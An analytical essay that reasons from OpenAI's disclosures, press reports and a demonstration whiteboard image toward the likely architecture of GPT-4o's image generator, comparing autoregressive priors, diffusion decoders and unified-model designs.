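# Inferring the architecture of GPT-4o image generation from OpenAI's disclosures and from its outputs

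## The possible designs and the five questions that separate them

4o image generation is the image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT on 25 March 2025. Before then, ChatGPT passed users' requests for pictures to a separate model, DALL·E 3. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) presented the new generator as part of GPT-4o, the company's model for text, images and sound. On 23 April, OpenAI began selling it to developers as gpt-image-1. OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) identifies gpt-image-1 as the model behind the ChatGPT feature, so by OpenAI's account, observations made under either name describe the same generator.

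Users made more than 700 million images with GPT-4o's image generator in the first week, but OpenAI has disclosed little about how it works. In *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tried it on more than twenty kinds of task soon after the launch but declined to speculate about its design, because they knew of no definitive evidence. Other researchers did speculate, and some ran tests. Judging those tests requires knowing the designs that were available in early 2025, most of which differ in ways that are not obvious from a finished image.

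OpenAI announced a successor, gpt-image-1.5, on 16 December 2025 (*The new ChatGPT Images is here*, 2025). Three more followed in 2026: gpt-image-2 on 21 April (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0*, 2026), gpt-image-2.5 on 8 September (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026) and gpt-image-2.6 on 4 November (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). Evidence about one of these models may not hold for the next. According to the programmer Simon Willison's *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, likened the step from gpt-image-1 to gpt-image-2 to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-5. The comparison may be salesmanship, and more training could explain the gain just as well as a new design. OpenAI's documents do not help decide between these explanations. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* has one paragraph on training data and a good deal on safety tests, but nothing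 on architecture.

### Diffusion and autoregression

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise from it. For training, engineers take a real picture $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ runs from almost 1 at the first step, where the picture is nearly intact, to almost 0 at the last, where little but noise remains. A network $\varepsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy picture, the step number $t$ and the caption $c$, and learns to estimate the noise that went in. Generation starts from pure noise and runs the steps backwards:

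$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right)+\sigma_t z$$

Each step subtracts a share of the estimated noise, rescales the result, and adds back a little fresh noise $z$. Here $\alpha_t$ is the ratio of $\bar\alpha_t$ to $\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of fresh noise. Every step changes every part of the image, so sky and foreground emerge together. Rough layout appears first and fine texture last.

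An autoregressive model produces the parts of an image one at a time, each depending on those before it, much as a language model produces a sentence. The mathematics is the chain rule of probability:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

At step $i$ the network outputs a probability for every possible value of $x_i$. The program draws one value, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. A caption is an added condition in every factor. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) writes each factor as $p(t_n\mid t_{<n},y)$, where $y$ is the text.

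The chain rule of probability holds for any way of dividing an image into parts and for any order of the parts, so knowing only that a model is "autoregressive" tells us little about its design. The parts can be pixels, patches or entire low-resolution images, and the model can generate them row by row or in a shuffled order.

A plain autoregressive model needs a long series of passes through the network, one for each patch, so doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of passes. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, gives 30 seconds on one graphics processor as a possible time for a single image. Diffusion models also need repeated passes, but the number of passes does not grow with the number of patches.

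### Tokenizers and decoders

Neither method has to work on pixels. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021), the paper on OpenAI's first DALL·E, gives two reasons for avoiding them. A transformer (the type of network behind language models) would need an excessive amount of memory to handle a high-resolution image pixel by pixel. It would also use much of its capacity on fine detail rather than on the larger structure that makes objects recognisable.

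So engineers first train a visual tokenizer, which turns the image into a much shorter sequence of image tokens. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, set out the usual procedure. An encoder shrinks the image to a grid of vectors. A quantizer compares each vector with a learned list of vectors, the codebook, finds the nearest entry, and keeps only that entry's number:

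$$q^{(i,j)}=\arg\min_{v}\left\lVert Z_v-f^{(i,j)}\right\rVert$$

Here $f^{(i,j)}$ is the vector at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z_v$ is entry $v$ of the codebook. A decoder then looks up each number's entry in the codebook and rebuilds the picture from those entries. Training pushes the rebuilt picture towards the original. *MVAR* (2025) traces the idea to the VQ-VAE of 2017. The VQ-GAN of 2021 improved the codes with a perceptual measure of similarity and an adversary, a second network that learns to tell rebuilt pictures from real ones.

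The first DALL·E shows how much this compresses an image. Its tokenizer turned a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, each one of 8,192 possible codes. This reduced 196,608 colour values to 1,024 tokens, a factor of 192. A choice among 8,192 codes carries 13 bits, so the decoder received about 1.7 kilobytes of information about the picture. Ramesh and colleagues show that the compression lost details such as the texture of a cat's fur, the writing on a storefront and thin lines in an illustration.

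Tokens produced this way are discrete. Without the quantizer, the vectors themselves serve as tokens, and the tokens are continuous. Continuous tokens can preserve more of the picture, but they are harder for an autoregressive model to generate. With 8,192 codes, the model can output a probability for each code and draw one. It can't list a probability for every possible vector of real numbers, so a model with continuous tokens needs another way to draw the next one.

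### The candidate designs

The systems below predate 4o image generation. They are part of the history of the ideas, but OpenAI need not have copied any of them exactly.

The first DALL·E is the clearest example of **raster-order discrete tokens with a token decoder**. Its 12-billion-parameter transformer received up to 256 text tokens from the caption and then produced 1,024 image tokens one by one, and a token decoder turned the full grid into pixels in a single pass. *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* (2021) describes it as a text-conditioned form of Image GPT, an earlier OpenAI model that sampled its tokens in raster order (left to right and top to bottom). *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023) explains that Google's Parti (2022) uses a separate encoder for the text, a transformer to predict the image tokens, and a component called ViT-VQGAN to convert them to pixels. Google scaled Parti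 to 20 billion parameters. LlamaGen (2024) used the same approach with the architecture of Meta's Llama language models.

Image quality alone does not rule this design out, though by 2025 some considered it old-fashioned. *GPT-ImgEval* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists LlamaGen at 0.32 and GPT-4o at 0.84 on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture has the right objects, counts, colours and positions. But the same table lists Janus-Pro at 0.80, and Janus-Pro also draws discrete tokens one after another and decodes them in a single pass. Chen and colleagues suspect that the scale of data, parameters and computing explains much of GPT-4o's success, possibly more than any novelty of architecture. If they are right, good pictures are weak evidence for any particular design.

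**Next-scale prediction.** Tian and colleagues kept discrete tokens and changed what counts as one step. Their model, VAR, begins with a token map of 1 by 1, a single token for the entire image. It then produces a slightly larger map, then a larger one, up to the full grid:

$$p(r_1,\ldots,r_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(r_k\mid r_1,\ldots,r_{k-1})$$

Each $r_k$ is a complete map, and the model samples all the tokens within a map at once. The tokenizer encodes the image at the coarsest scale, subtracts the result from the image, encodes the remainder at the next scale, and so on. The decoder adds the maps together and converts the sum to pixels in a single pass. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* notes that the late scales supply the local details that make a thing recognisable, such as those of a face.

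Next-scale prediction is much faster than raster order. For a grid of $n$ by $n$ tokens, raster order takes $n^2$ steps and computation that grows as $n^6$, which next-scale prediction cuts to $n^4$. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, VAR ran 20 times faster than its raster-order baseline. It also improved the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 18.65 to 1.73 (lower is better). *MVAR* criticizes VAR's heavy memory use in training and generation.

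Tian and colleagues also argue that raster order violates a mathematical premise, because neighbouring tokens depend on each other in both directions while the model predicts each token only from earlier ones. But the chain rule of probability holds whatever the dependencies are. Their argument makes more sense as a claim that some orders give the network harder predictions to learn than others. That gives OpenAI a reason to have considered next-scale prediction, but it doesn't prove that raster order could not work.

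**An autoregressive model with a diffusion decoder.** A transformer first predicts a sequence of image tokens. A diffusion model then generates the picture from noise, conditioned on the tokens at every denoising step. The tokens largely determine content and layout, and the diffusion model adds fine texture. Because the starting noise is random, the same tokens can produce slightly different pictures, whereas a single-pass token decoder always produces the same picture from the same tokens.

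OpenAI had used a similar design in DALL·E 2 (2022), where one network turned the caption into a vector representing the image and a diffusion model produced the picture from that vector. Chen and colleagues describe a related group of systems in which a language model plans the image and passes an intermediate representation to a generator. They report that these systems have trouble keeping content consistent, particularly when the input is an image. Yan and colleagues think GPT-4o more likely uses a diffusion decoder than next-scale prediction.

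**Diffusion applied token by token.** MAR, which Tianhong Li and colleagues published in 2024, uses diffusion to sample continuous tokens. The transformer takes the tokens generated so far and outputs a vector for the position to fill. Guided by that vector, a small diffusion network turns noise into one token. The model adds this token to the others and repeats the process at another position. MAR fills positions in random order and several at a time, though the method also works in raster order. Once the grid is complete, an ordinary decoder turns it into pixels in a single pass.

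MAR uses diffusion to generate each token, then converts the tokens to pixels without diffusion. It is easy to confuse with a design that has a diffusion decoder, which uses diffusion to produce the pixels, and the difference matters for the tests.

**One transformer with two training objectives.** Transfusion, from researchers at Meta and elsewhere (2024), trains a single transformer on text and images together. On text it learns to predict the next token. On images, which enter as continuous patches, it learns to remove noise. The training loss is a weighted sum:

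$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}}$$

When asked for a picture, the model generates text until it emits a start-of-image marker. The program then appends a block of pure noise, and the transformer denoises all the block's patches together over many passes. Each patch can attend to every other patch in the block. Afterwards the model emits an end marker and can continue with text, while a decoder turns the finished patches into pixels.

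Transfusion is only partly autoregressive. It generates text autoregressively and conditions each image on whatever came before it in the conversation, but it doesn't generate any part of an image before any other part. Researchers still use the label loosely. Yan and colleagues list Transfusion as "AR" in their GenEval table, and they list another model, JanusFlow, as "AR" there but as "AR (Diffusion)" in another table of the same paper. So when OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) calls 4o image generation autoregressive, that rules out fewer designs than it seems to.

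Another design, MaskGIT, predicts many discrete tokens in parallel and fills in the rest over a few rounds. Chen and colleagues point to a growing family of models that apply a form of diffusion to discrete tokens for both text and images. An engineer could also combine designs, for example by attaching a diffusion decoder to a next-scale model or by denoising an image in blocks from top to bottom.

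### The five questions

Since the parts combine so freely, asking which named system GPT-4o resembles is less useful than asking about each part.

1. Does the model predict image tokens one after another, or does the entire image take shape together?
2. If there is a sequence, what is its order?
3. How do the tokens become pixels: in a single pass, or through a diffusion decoder?
4. Are the tokens discrete or continuous?
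5. Does the network that writes ChatGPT's replies also produce the image tokens, or does it call on another network?

The designs answer the first four as follows.

| Design | One after another? | Order | Tokens to pixels | Kind of token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raster-order tokens (DALL·E 1, Parti, LlamaGen) | Yes, token by token | Raster | Token decoder, single pass | Discrete |
| Next-scale prediction (VAR) | Yes, map by map | Coarse to fine | Token decoder, single pass | Discrete |
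| Autoregressive model with diffusion decoder | Yes | Any | Diffusion decoder | Either |
| Diffusion token by token (MAR) | Yes, one or several at a time | Random in MAR; raster possible | Single pass | Continuous |
| One transformer, two objectives (Transfusion) | No | None within the image | Single pass | Continuous |

Diffusion appears in three of the five rows and has a different role in each. Showing that GPT-4o uses diffusion somewhere would rule out the first two rows as they stand, but would not establish whether the tokens come in sequence. Showing that the tokens are continuous would leave the same three rows. A picture that appears on the user's screen from top to bottom suggests an order, but it cannot establish what kind of token the model uses or whether the display follows the computation.

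The fifth question has no column because every design is compatible with either answer. The first DALL·E used one transformer to model captions and images as a single stream of tokens, but it was not a chat model. OpenAI could likewise have trained a Transfusion-style network on text and images and connected it to ChatGPT as a separate tool. It could also have trained GPT-4o itself to generate image tokens and used a separate diffusion decoder to turn them into pixels. GPT-4o would then determine the picture's content, but it would be only partly true that GPT-4o draws the image.

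## What OpenAI said, and the whiteboard picture

OpenAI has made one plain statement about what kind of model 4o image generation is, in the addendum to the GPT-4o system card, a safety document from launch day. After describing DALL·E as a diffusion model, OpenAI writes that "4o image generation is an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". The sentence is easy to miss because OpenAI's web page for the addendum has only the introduction, and the sentence is in the full PDF, just before a list of new risks.

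OpenAI was writing about safety, and its technical wording is loose. The first DALL·E was also autoregressive, as the blog post *Adventures in pixel space* (2025) pointed out five days after the launch, so OpenAI's contrast with DALL·E holds only for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. OpenAI also credits "this fundamental difference" with several new capabilities, including photorealism and the transformation of uploaded images, though diffusion models could already do both.

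Even so, the sentence answers the first of the five questions: the model predicts parts of an image in sequence. It is also some evidence against a design like Transfusion, which produces the picture by denoising, because OpenAI says denoising is what sets DALL·E apart from GPT-4o. The evidence is limited because researchers also call models like Transfusion autoregressive. The sentence doesn't specify the order of the parts, the kind of token, or how tokens become pixels.

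The phrase "natively embedded" is weaker evidence on the fifth question than it seems, because ChatGPT is a product, and a separate network connected to the chat would also be embedded in it. OpenAI goes further in the introduction, where it places the generator "deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o. But the same document also describes a call to an image generation "tool", which matters for whether the chat model itself generates the image.

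The launch announcement is vaguer. OpenAI writes that it trained its models on the "joint distribution of online images and text", so that they learned how images relate to language and to each other. A joint distribution covers both things together, and the chain rule splits it in either direction:

$$p(\text{image},\text{text})=p(\text{text})\,p(\text{image}\mid\text{text})=p(\text{image})\,p(\text{text}\mid\text{image})$$

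An ordinary text-to-image model learns only $p(\text{image}\mid\text{text})$, the probability of a picture given its caption. A model of the joint distribution can also caption pictures, or continue a web page that mixes several pictures with prose. The term "joint distribution" describes what the model learned but doesn't specify the method, so even Transfusion is consistent with it.

OpenAI also warned users that pictures could take up to a minute to generate because they were more detailed. A long series of passes through a large network would be slow, but so would many rounds of denoising with a network of the same size.

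### What Goh told The Verge

The Verge's launch-day article, *OpenAI rolls out image generation powered by GPT-4o to ChatGPT*, gives an order of generation, which OpenAI's documents do not. Robison wrote that the system generates images "sequentially from left to right and top to bottom", whereas diffusion models create the entire image at once. She had interviewed Gabriel Goh, the research lead for image generation, but she did not put the sentence in quotation marks or attribute it to anyone, so it may not be his description.

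In the next sentence Robison writes that Goh "speculates" that this technical difference could explain the better lettering and binding. Binding means keeping each property attached to the right object, so that a request for a blue star and a red triangle does not produce a red star. Goh must therefore have discussed the difference between autoregression and diffusion, and presumably accepted that the new system was autoregressive. It is unclear whether he specified the order, which Robison could have got from him, from the briefing that OpenAI held before the launch, or from general knowledge of autoregressive image models. *Adventures in pixel space* describes such models in almost the same way, saying that they "generally" move from the top left to the bottom right.

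Goh's quoted words contain very little about architecture. He called the model "a step change above previous models" and used the word "omnimodal", which Robison explained as able to generate any kind of data. In PetaPixel's *ChatGPT's New AI Image Generator Looks Scarily Good* (2025), her explanation reads as part of what Goh told The Verge. Robison also reports Goh as saying that the generator can bind attributes for 15 to 20 objects, while OpenAI's announcement gives 10 to 20. These discrepancies are small, but they are a reason not to rely much on the exact wording of a paraphrase.

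The speculation is reasonable, because a model that draws a word one piece at a time can take into account the letters it has already drawn. But Goh also told Robison that good lettering took "many, many months" of iteration and came from small improvements, which sounds more like the result of training and data than of a change in architecture. LlamaGen also generates tokens in sequence, and it scored far below GPT-4o on GenEval. So autoregression is not sufficient for good binding, and nothing Goh said shows that it is necessary.

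### The text on the board

The most detailed description of a design in OpenAI's launch material appears in a picture, the first example in the announcement. The picture resembles a phone photograph of a woman in an OpenAI T-shirt writing on a glass whiteboard in a room overlooking the Bay Bridge. In a second picture, she turns round to high-five the photographer.

OpenAI printed the prompt beside the picture, and the prompt contains every word on the board. The model copied text that a person had typed, so the board is no evidence that GPT-4o has information about how it works. OpenAI labelled both pictures "Best of 8", meaning that someone chose each from eight attempts. This selection matters for judging how reliably the model can write text on a whiteboard, but it doesn't affect the content, which was the same in all eight requests.

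The text begins with a supposition: suppose we "directly model p(text, pixels, sound)" with "one big autoregressive transformer". Four advantages follow. Image generation could draw on the model's knowledge of the world, lettering would improve, the model could learn from examples in its context, and a single set of post-training methods would serve every kind of data. Then come two drawbacks, "varying bit-rate across modalities" and "compute not adaptive", and two fixes. At the bottom right is a one-line diagram:

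`tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels`

The whiteboard starts with "one big autoregressive transformer" that predicts pixels directly, and the fixes that follow change that design. Anyone who quotes only the opening is therefore describing a design that is rejected later on the board.

### Two problems and two fixes

The drawbacks get seven words between them, so the explanation has to come from what engineers know about such models.

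**Bit rate.** Text, images and sound need very different numbers of bits to convey a similar amount of meaning. A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, takes 24,000 bits. An uncompressed picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, takes about 25 million bits, about as many as a thousand such pages. Sound also takes far more bits than text. One channel at CD quality uses 705,600 bits a second, while the words someone speaks in a second at a normal pace come to perhaps 15 characters, or 120 bits of text.

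A single autoregressive model handles all this as one sequence, and its training loss has one term for each element:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i\in\text{text}}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})-\sum_{i\in\text{pixels}}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})-\sum_{i\in\text{sound}}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

A 20-token caption adds 20 terms to the training loss, while its picture adds more than 3 million, one for each colour value. Training would therefore mostly teach the network to predict pixels, even though many of their values depend on camera noise that no model could predict. Engineers can give the pixel terms less weight, but that doesn't shorten the sequence.

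**Computation.** A transformer does about the same amount of work for every element: roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, excluding attention (the mechanism by which each element draws on the others). A network the size of the first DALL·E, with 12 billion parameters, would therefore use about 24 billion operations on each colour value, whether the value is in the middle of a clear sky or helps distinguish an E from an F on a sign. Even a 256 by 256 pixel picture would need about 4.7 quadrillion operations, most of them for values that are easy to predict or not worth predicting.

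The first fix, "model compressed representations", means using image tokens. With the first DALL·E's tokenizer, those 4.7 quadrillion operations would fall to about 25 trillion. The tokenizer also made the bit rates of text and images similar. An image token carried at most 13 bits, and a caption token, from a vocabulary of 16,384, carried at most 14.

If the whiteboard is accurate, GPT-4o predicts a compressed representation of the image rather than raw pixels. This does little to distinguish it from other generative models, because almost all of them use compression. *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025), a long technical post published three weeks after the launch, describes generation from a compact representation as the norm for images, sound and video.

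The second fix is more specific: "compose autoregressive prior with a powerful decoder". Here the prior is the model that decides which image tokens are likely for a given request, and the decoder produces a picture from them. With $y$ for the request, $z$ for the tokens and $x$ for the picture, the composition is:

$$p(x\mid y)=\sum_{z}\;\underbrace{p(x\mid z)}_{\text{decoder}}\;\underbrace{\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(z_i\mid z_1,\ldots,z_{i-1},y)}_{\text{autoregressive prior}}$$

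(For continuous tokens, an integral replaces the sum.) To make a picture, the program samples $z$ from the prior, one token at a time, and then samples $x$ from the decoder.

The decoder has to be powerful because compression throws information away. Many slightly different pictures fit the same tokens, with the fur or brickwork arranged differently in each. A single-pass decoder trained only to match the original as closely as possible tends to produce an average of these pictures, which looks blurred. Adversarial training reduces the blur, while a diffusion decoder avoids the averaging by generating one plausible version of the details. A decoder that can generate good detail also lets engineers compress images more, so the large transformer has fewer tokens to predict.

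This answers the complaint about bit rate fairly well, but the complaint about computation only in part. The decoder takes over the fine detail, and engineers can choose how many denoising steps to run. But if the tokens form a regular grid, the transformer still spends as much computation on a patch of sky as on a patch of face. Fully adapting computation to the image would require something like a tokenizer that uses fewer tokens for simple regions, and the whiteboard shows nothing of that kind.

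### Why the two labels are compatible

OpenAI calls the generator autoregressive in the addendum, and the diagram on the board includes diffusion. These descriptions are consistent, even though The Verge contrasts the two methods, because "autoregressive" describes the prior in the formula above and "diffusion" describes the decoder. A diffusion decoder can use the same kind of network as an ordinary diffusion model, $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$, with the image tokens $z$ in place of the caption $c$.

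People might also naturally name such a system after its prior, because the prior determines what is in the picture and roughly where, which is what most people mean by generating an image. By this convention, DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model because diffusion determines the content, and a system with an autoregressive prior is autoregressive whatever kind of decoder it has. So the addendum neither supports nor excludes a diffusion decoder, and evidence for one has to come from the whiteboard or the images.

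The whiteboard contains answers to the first of the five questions (the prior is autoregressive) and the third (diffusion produces the pixels). It doesn't specify an order or whether the tokens are discrete or continuous, since "compressed representations" could mean either. On the fifth question, "one big" transformer suggests that the same network handles text and images, but the phrase is part of the supposition at the top of the board, and the diagram adds a second component.

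The diagram also leaves room for more than one mechanism. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, reported the "best guesses" after the launch as an autoregressive first pass, tile by tile from the top left, followed by a diffusion model that starts from the resulting rough image instead of from random noise. That differs from the diffusion decoder described so far. If $\hat{x}$ is the rough picture, the diffusion model would begin at some intermediate step $s$:

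$$x_s=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,\hat{x}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\,\varepsilon$$

A decoder that starts from a rough picture would already have the layout when it begins removing noise, whereas an ordinary diffusion decoder has to get the layout from the tokens. The system would also need some way to produce the rough picture before diffusion begins. A diagram with a transformer, an arrow and a box marked "diffusion" fits either mechanism.

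MAR fits less well, because the diagram has no box for the ordinary decoder that MAR needs between the tokens and the pixels. But the diagram is a single line on a pretend whiteboard, and its author may have left things out.

### OpenAI's earlier decoders

OpenAI had already built most of what the board describes. Its 2022 paper on DALL·E 2 used the same terms for that system's two parts, a "prior" and a diffusion "decoder". The researchers tried two versions of the prior, one of them autoregressive.

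That autoregressive prior worked on an image embedding, a single vector that summarises the entire picture. The researchers reduced the vector from 1,024 numbers to 319, rounded each to one of 1,024 levels, and trained a transformer to predict the levels in sequence. They ordered the numbers by how much of the variation between images each one explained. So in 2022 OpenAI had a working system with an autoregressive prior and a diffusion decoder, and the order in which the prior predicted the numbers did not depend on position in the picture. The researchers preferred the other prior, which used diffusion, because it needed less computation and gave better pictures.

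This precedent shows that the second fix was a familiar idea at OpenAI, but also that the company had once tested it and chosen something else. The reasons for that choice may not have applied by 2025. The advantages listed on the board come mostly from sharing one transformer between text and images, which DALL·E 2 was never meant to do.

DALL·E 3's decoder came closer. The main diffusion process ran on a compressed representation borrowed from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and OpenAI trained a second diffusion model to turn that representation into pixels. In their paper, the researchers reported clear improvements in fine details such as text and faces. Decoding by diffusion is normally slow, so they used consistency distillation, which trains a network to go most of the way from noise to a finished picture in one step. This cut decoding to two steps. In November 2023 OpenAI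 released the Consistency Decoder, a decoder of this kind, as a replacement for the one in Stable Diffusion.

By the launch of 4o image generation, OpenAI had a fast diffusion decoder that was good at lettering, which people also praised in the new generator. OpenAI's credits for 4o image generation include four of the DALL·E 2 paper's five authors (Aditya Ramesh, Prafulla Dhariwal, Alex Nichol and Casey Chu) and Yang Song, who led the work on consistency models. They also include Huiwen Chang, the first author of MaskGIT, which has no diffusion decoder. A team with this range of experience could have built the board's design or any of the other candidates, so the credits don't make the board's design much more probable.

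### A hint or a demonstration

The Decoder's *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI first presented GPT-4o's image generation in May 2024, ten months before releasing it. That month Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a picture made with GPT-4o of someone writing on a blackboard. The text has the same heading as the whiteboard, "Transfer between Modalities", and the same supposition about modelling text, pixels and sound with one big autoregressive transformer. It ends with the question "What are the pros and cons?"

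The 2025 board keeps the opening and adds an answer to the question, with the advantages, the drawbacks, the fixes and the diagram. The 2024 version mentions neither the decoder nor diffusion. The design may have changed in the intervening ten months, or the shorter text may have had no room for these details. The two pictures don't show which explanation is right, so the generator OpenAI showed in 2024 may not be the one it released.

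The opening line has since been treated as more authoritative than it was. *Thoughts on GPT-4o Image Generation*, a blog post from launch day, drops the word "suppose" and states that OpenAI described GPT-4o at its introduction as combining all modalities with "one big autoregressive transformer".

The whiteboard can be explained without treating it as a hint about the architecture. Lettering was a weak point of image generators, and a board full of messy handwriting, equations and brackets shows off an improvement. Long text was still a real test, and heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* reports that the generator did not always carry German text over correctly from one picture to another. Reusing the 2024 text also lets viewers compare the old lettering with the new. The prompt asks for the photographer's reflection in the glass as well, and the follow-up picture shows that the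 writing can stay intact when the viewpoint changes. Other prompts in the announcement serve similar purposes, such as those for invented street signs for witches and a patent drawing of a vehicle with triangular wheels, and nobody treats those as disclosures.

A demonstration of lettering could have used any text, but whoever wrote this prompt chose a coherent technical argument. It included drawbacks that an advertisement does not need and a solution whose pieces OpenAI's researchers had already built. The design on the whiteboard is also consistent with the addendum, which OpenAI published the same day. If the generator had used next-scale prediction with a single-pass decoder, its developers would have had no obvious reason to put a box marked "diffusion" in the diagram. "Autoregressive prior" would also have been a strange choice of words if the generator had worked like Transfusion.

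The hint seems the likelier reading, though the two are compatible, since a researcher who needs realistic writing for a whiteboard will probably use what is on the real one. The diagram still falls short of a specification, because real whiteboards include ideas that the team later drops, and OpenAI has never confirmed that the diagram shows the model it released. It is a good reason to treat an autoregressive prior with a diffusion decoder as the leading hypothesis, and to look for evidence against it in the images.

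### What OpenAI disclosed about later models

OpenAI disclosed less about its later models. When it released gpt-image-1.5 in December 2025, it again named Goh as research lead and cut the price of image inputs and outputs by 20 per cent from gpt-image-1's. Having the same research lead makes some continuity of approach plausible, but the lower price could reflect a cheaper design, better hardware or a commercial decision.

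When ChatGPT Images 2.0 launched in April 2026, OpenAI declined to answer a question at a press briefing about what kind of model it was, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that OpenAI would not specify whether the model used diffusion, autoregression or a hybrid, and called it only a "generalist model" or "GPT for images".

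"GPT for images" is a slogan that would suit any large model trained on a wide range of pictures, though it does hint at autoregression, since OpenAI's GPT language models predict one token after another. The refusal is just as hard to interpret. If OpenAI had kept its design, it could have repeated the sentence from the addendum with no apparent downside, so the refusal might suggest that something had changed. Or OpenAI may have decided to stop giving rivals even that much information, with Google competing for first place on the leaderboards. The old sentence remained available through OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0, which links to the PDF of the 2025 addendum but does not describe the new model's architecture.

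The Next Web does report one "architectural change" in Images 2.0, a thinking mode that plans the composition and searches the web before generating the image. OpenAI describes the mode as adding reasoning and tool use to the process, and users without it can still generate images with Images 2.0. A model could plan this way and then produce the image by any of the candidate methods.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Images 2.5 had cut the time to generate an image by up to half compared with Images 2.0. Fewer image tokens, fewer denoising steps or a smaller network could each have that effect. The system card names two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, and describes a test in which OpenAI had them write their reasoning and a final answer inside a generated picture. OpenAI calls this answering through the model's "native image modality". Like "natively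 embedded" in 2025, the phrase doesn't specify how many networks are involved.

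## Whether the chat model itself draws the image

OpenAI calls the generator "native", which people have understood in two ways. On the single-network reading, the network that writes ChatGPT's replies also produces the image tokens. It writes text until a picture is due, emits a marker that opens an image, continues with image tokens, and then returns to text. If $s$ is the entire conversation, words and pictures together, one set of weights $\theta$ predicts every element of it:

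$$p(s)=\prod_i p_\theta(s_i\mid s_{<i})$$

On the separate-model reading, the chat model writes a request $c$, and an image model with its own weights $\phi$ turns the request into image tokens $z$:

$$c\sim p_\theta(c\mid h),\qquad z\sim p_\phi(z\mid c,h')$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far and $h'$ is whatever part of it the software passes to the image model. ChatGPT used DALL·E 3 this way, and DALL·E 3 was unrelated to the chat model. But OpenAI could have copied GPT-4o's weights and trained the copy further on pictures, or trained two models side by side. The resulting image model would share much of GPT-4o's knowledge and could fairly be called "native".

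In an intermediate case, GPT-4o makes a tool call and a second copy of the same network draws the image, so $\phi=\theta$. A tool call therefore shows that drawing is a separate step, but not that the step uses different weights.

A model can also share only part of its network between interpreting and generating images. According to *What Generation Knows* (2026), early models that did both often used one dense network for everything, while later ones increasingly use specialised visual pathways for each task. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a fully shared design, in which one language model processes text, clean image tokens for understanding and noisy image tokens for generation.

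### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-4o

The strongest statement supporting the view that a single network produces both text and images comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, seven months before the image generator was released. The *System Card* lists images among GPT-4o's outputs and states that "all inputs and outputs are processed by the same neural network". At the time, ChatGPT still sent image requests to DALL·E 3. OpenAI evidently had a network that could produce both text and images, but the one it later released may have been a modified version.

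In the launch announcement, OpenAI calls image generation "now native to GPT-4o" and says GPT-4o can build on the images and text in a chat. A separate model could do that too if the software passed it the conversation. OpenAI also credits "aggressive post-training" (further training after the main run) for the model's visual fluency. Heavy training on images changes a network's weights and could make it worse at writing. Keeping a separate copy of the network for images would avoid that problem.

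In a footnote to the system card addendum, OpenAI writes that the launch triggered no tests under its Preparedness Framework (its procedure for assessing severe risks) beyond those already done for GPT-4o. This would make sense if the generator were GPT-4o, but also if it were a separate model and OpenAI thought that a model producing only pictures added little to those risks.

The account of the safety system sounds more like a description of two components. The "primary chat model" can first refuse to "trigger the image generation process". Then, after "a call to the 4o image generation tool", classifiers check the prompt and can stop the tool from drawing.

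OpenAI also gives safety results with and without the chat model's refusals. On prompts from human testers, the other safeguards alone avoided unsafe output 95.5 per cent of the time, and refusals raised this to 97.1 per cent. They also lowered the score for not refusing acceptable requests from 94.1 to 85.6 per cent. To get the results without refusals, OpenAI presumably sent prompts to the generator without letting the chat model refuse them. That is easy with two models, but engineers could do the same with one network by forcing it to emit the marker that opens an image.

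Another footnote fits the single-network reading better. In a comparison of bias, OpenAI explains that some prompts might never produce a DALL·E 3 picture because DALL·E 3 "is called via a tool call", which suggests that 4o image generation is not. I would put little weight on this, since the footnote is about normalising percentages and OpenAI calls the new generator a tool in the same document.

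### A separate model in the API

OpenAI lists the image model for developers under its own name, on its own page. *GPT Image 1* describes it as a "natively multimodal language model" that accepts text and images but returns only images. Language models normally produce text, so OpenAI may have switched off this model's text output, or it may call the model a language model because it began as one before OpenAI specialised it for images.

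Willison (2025), writing the day after gpt-image-1 went on sale, took it to be "a GPT-4o variant". He was therefore surprised that OpenAI offered it through the interface previously used for DALL·E rather than one of the interfaces for chat models.

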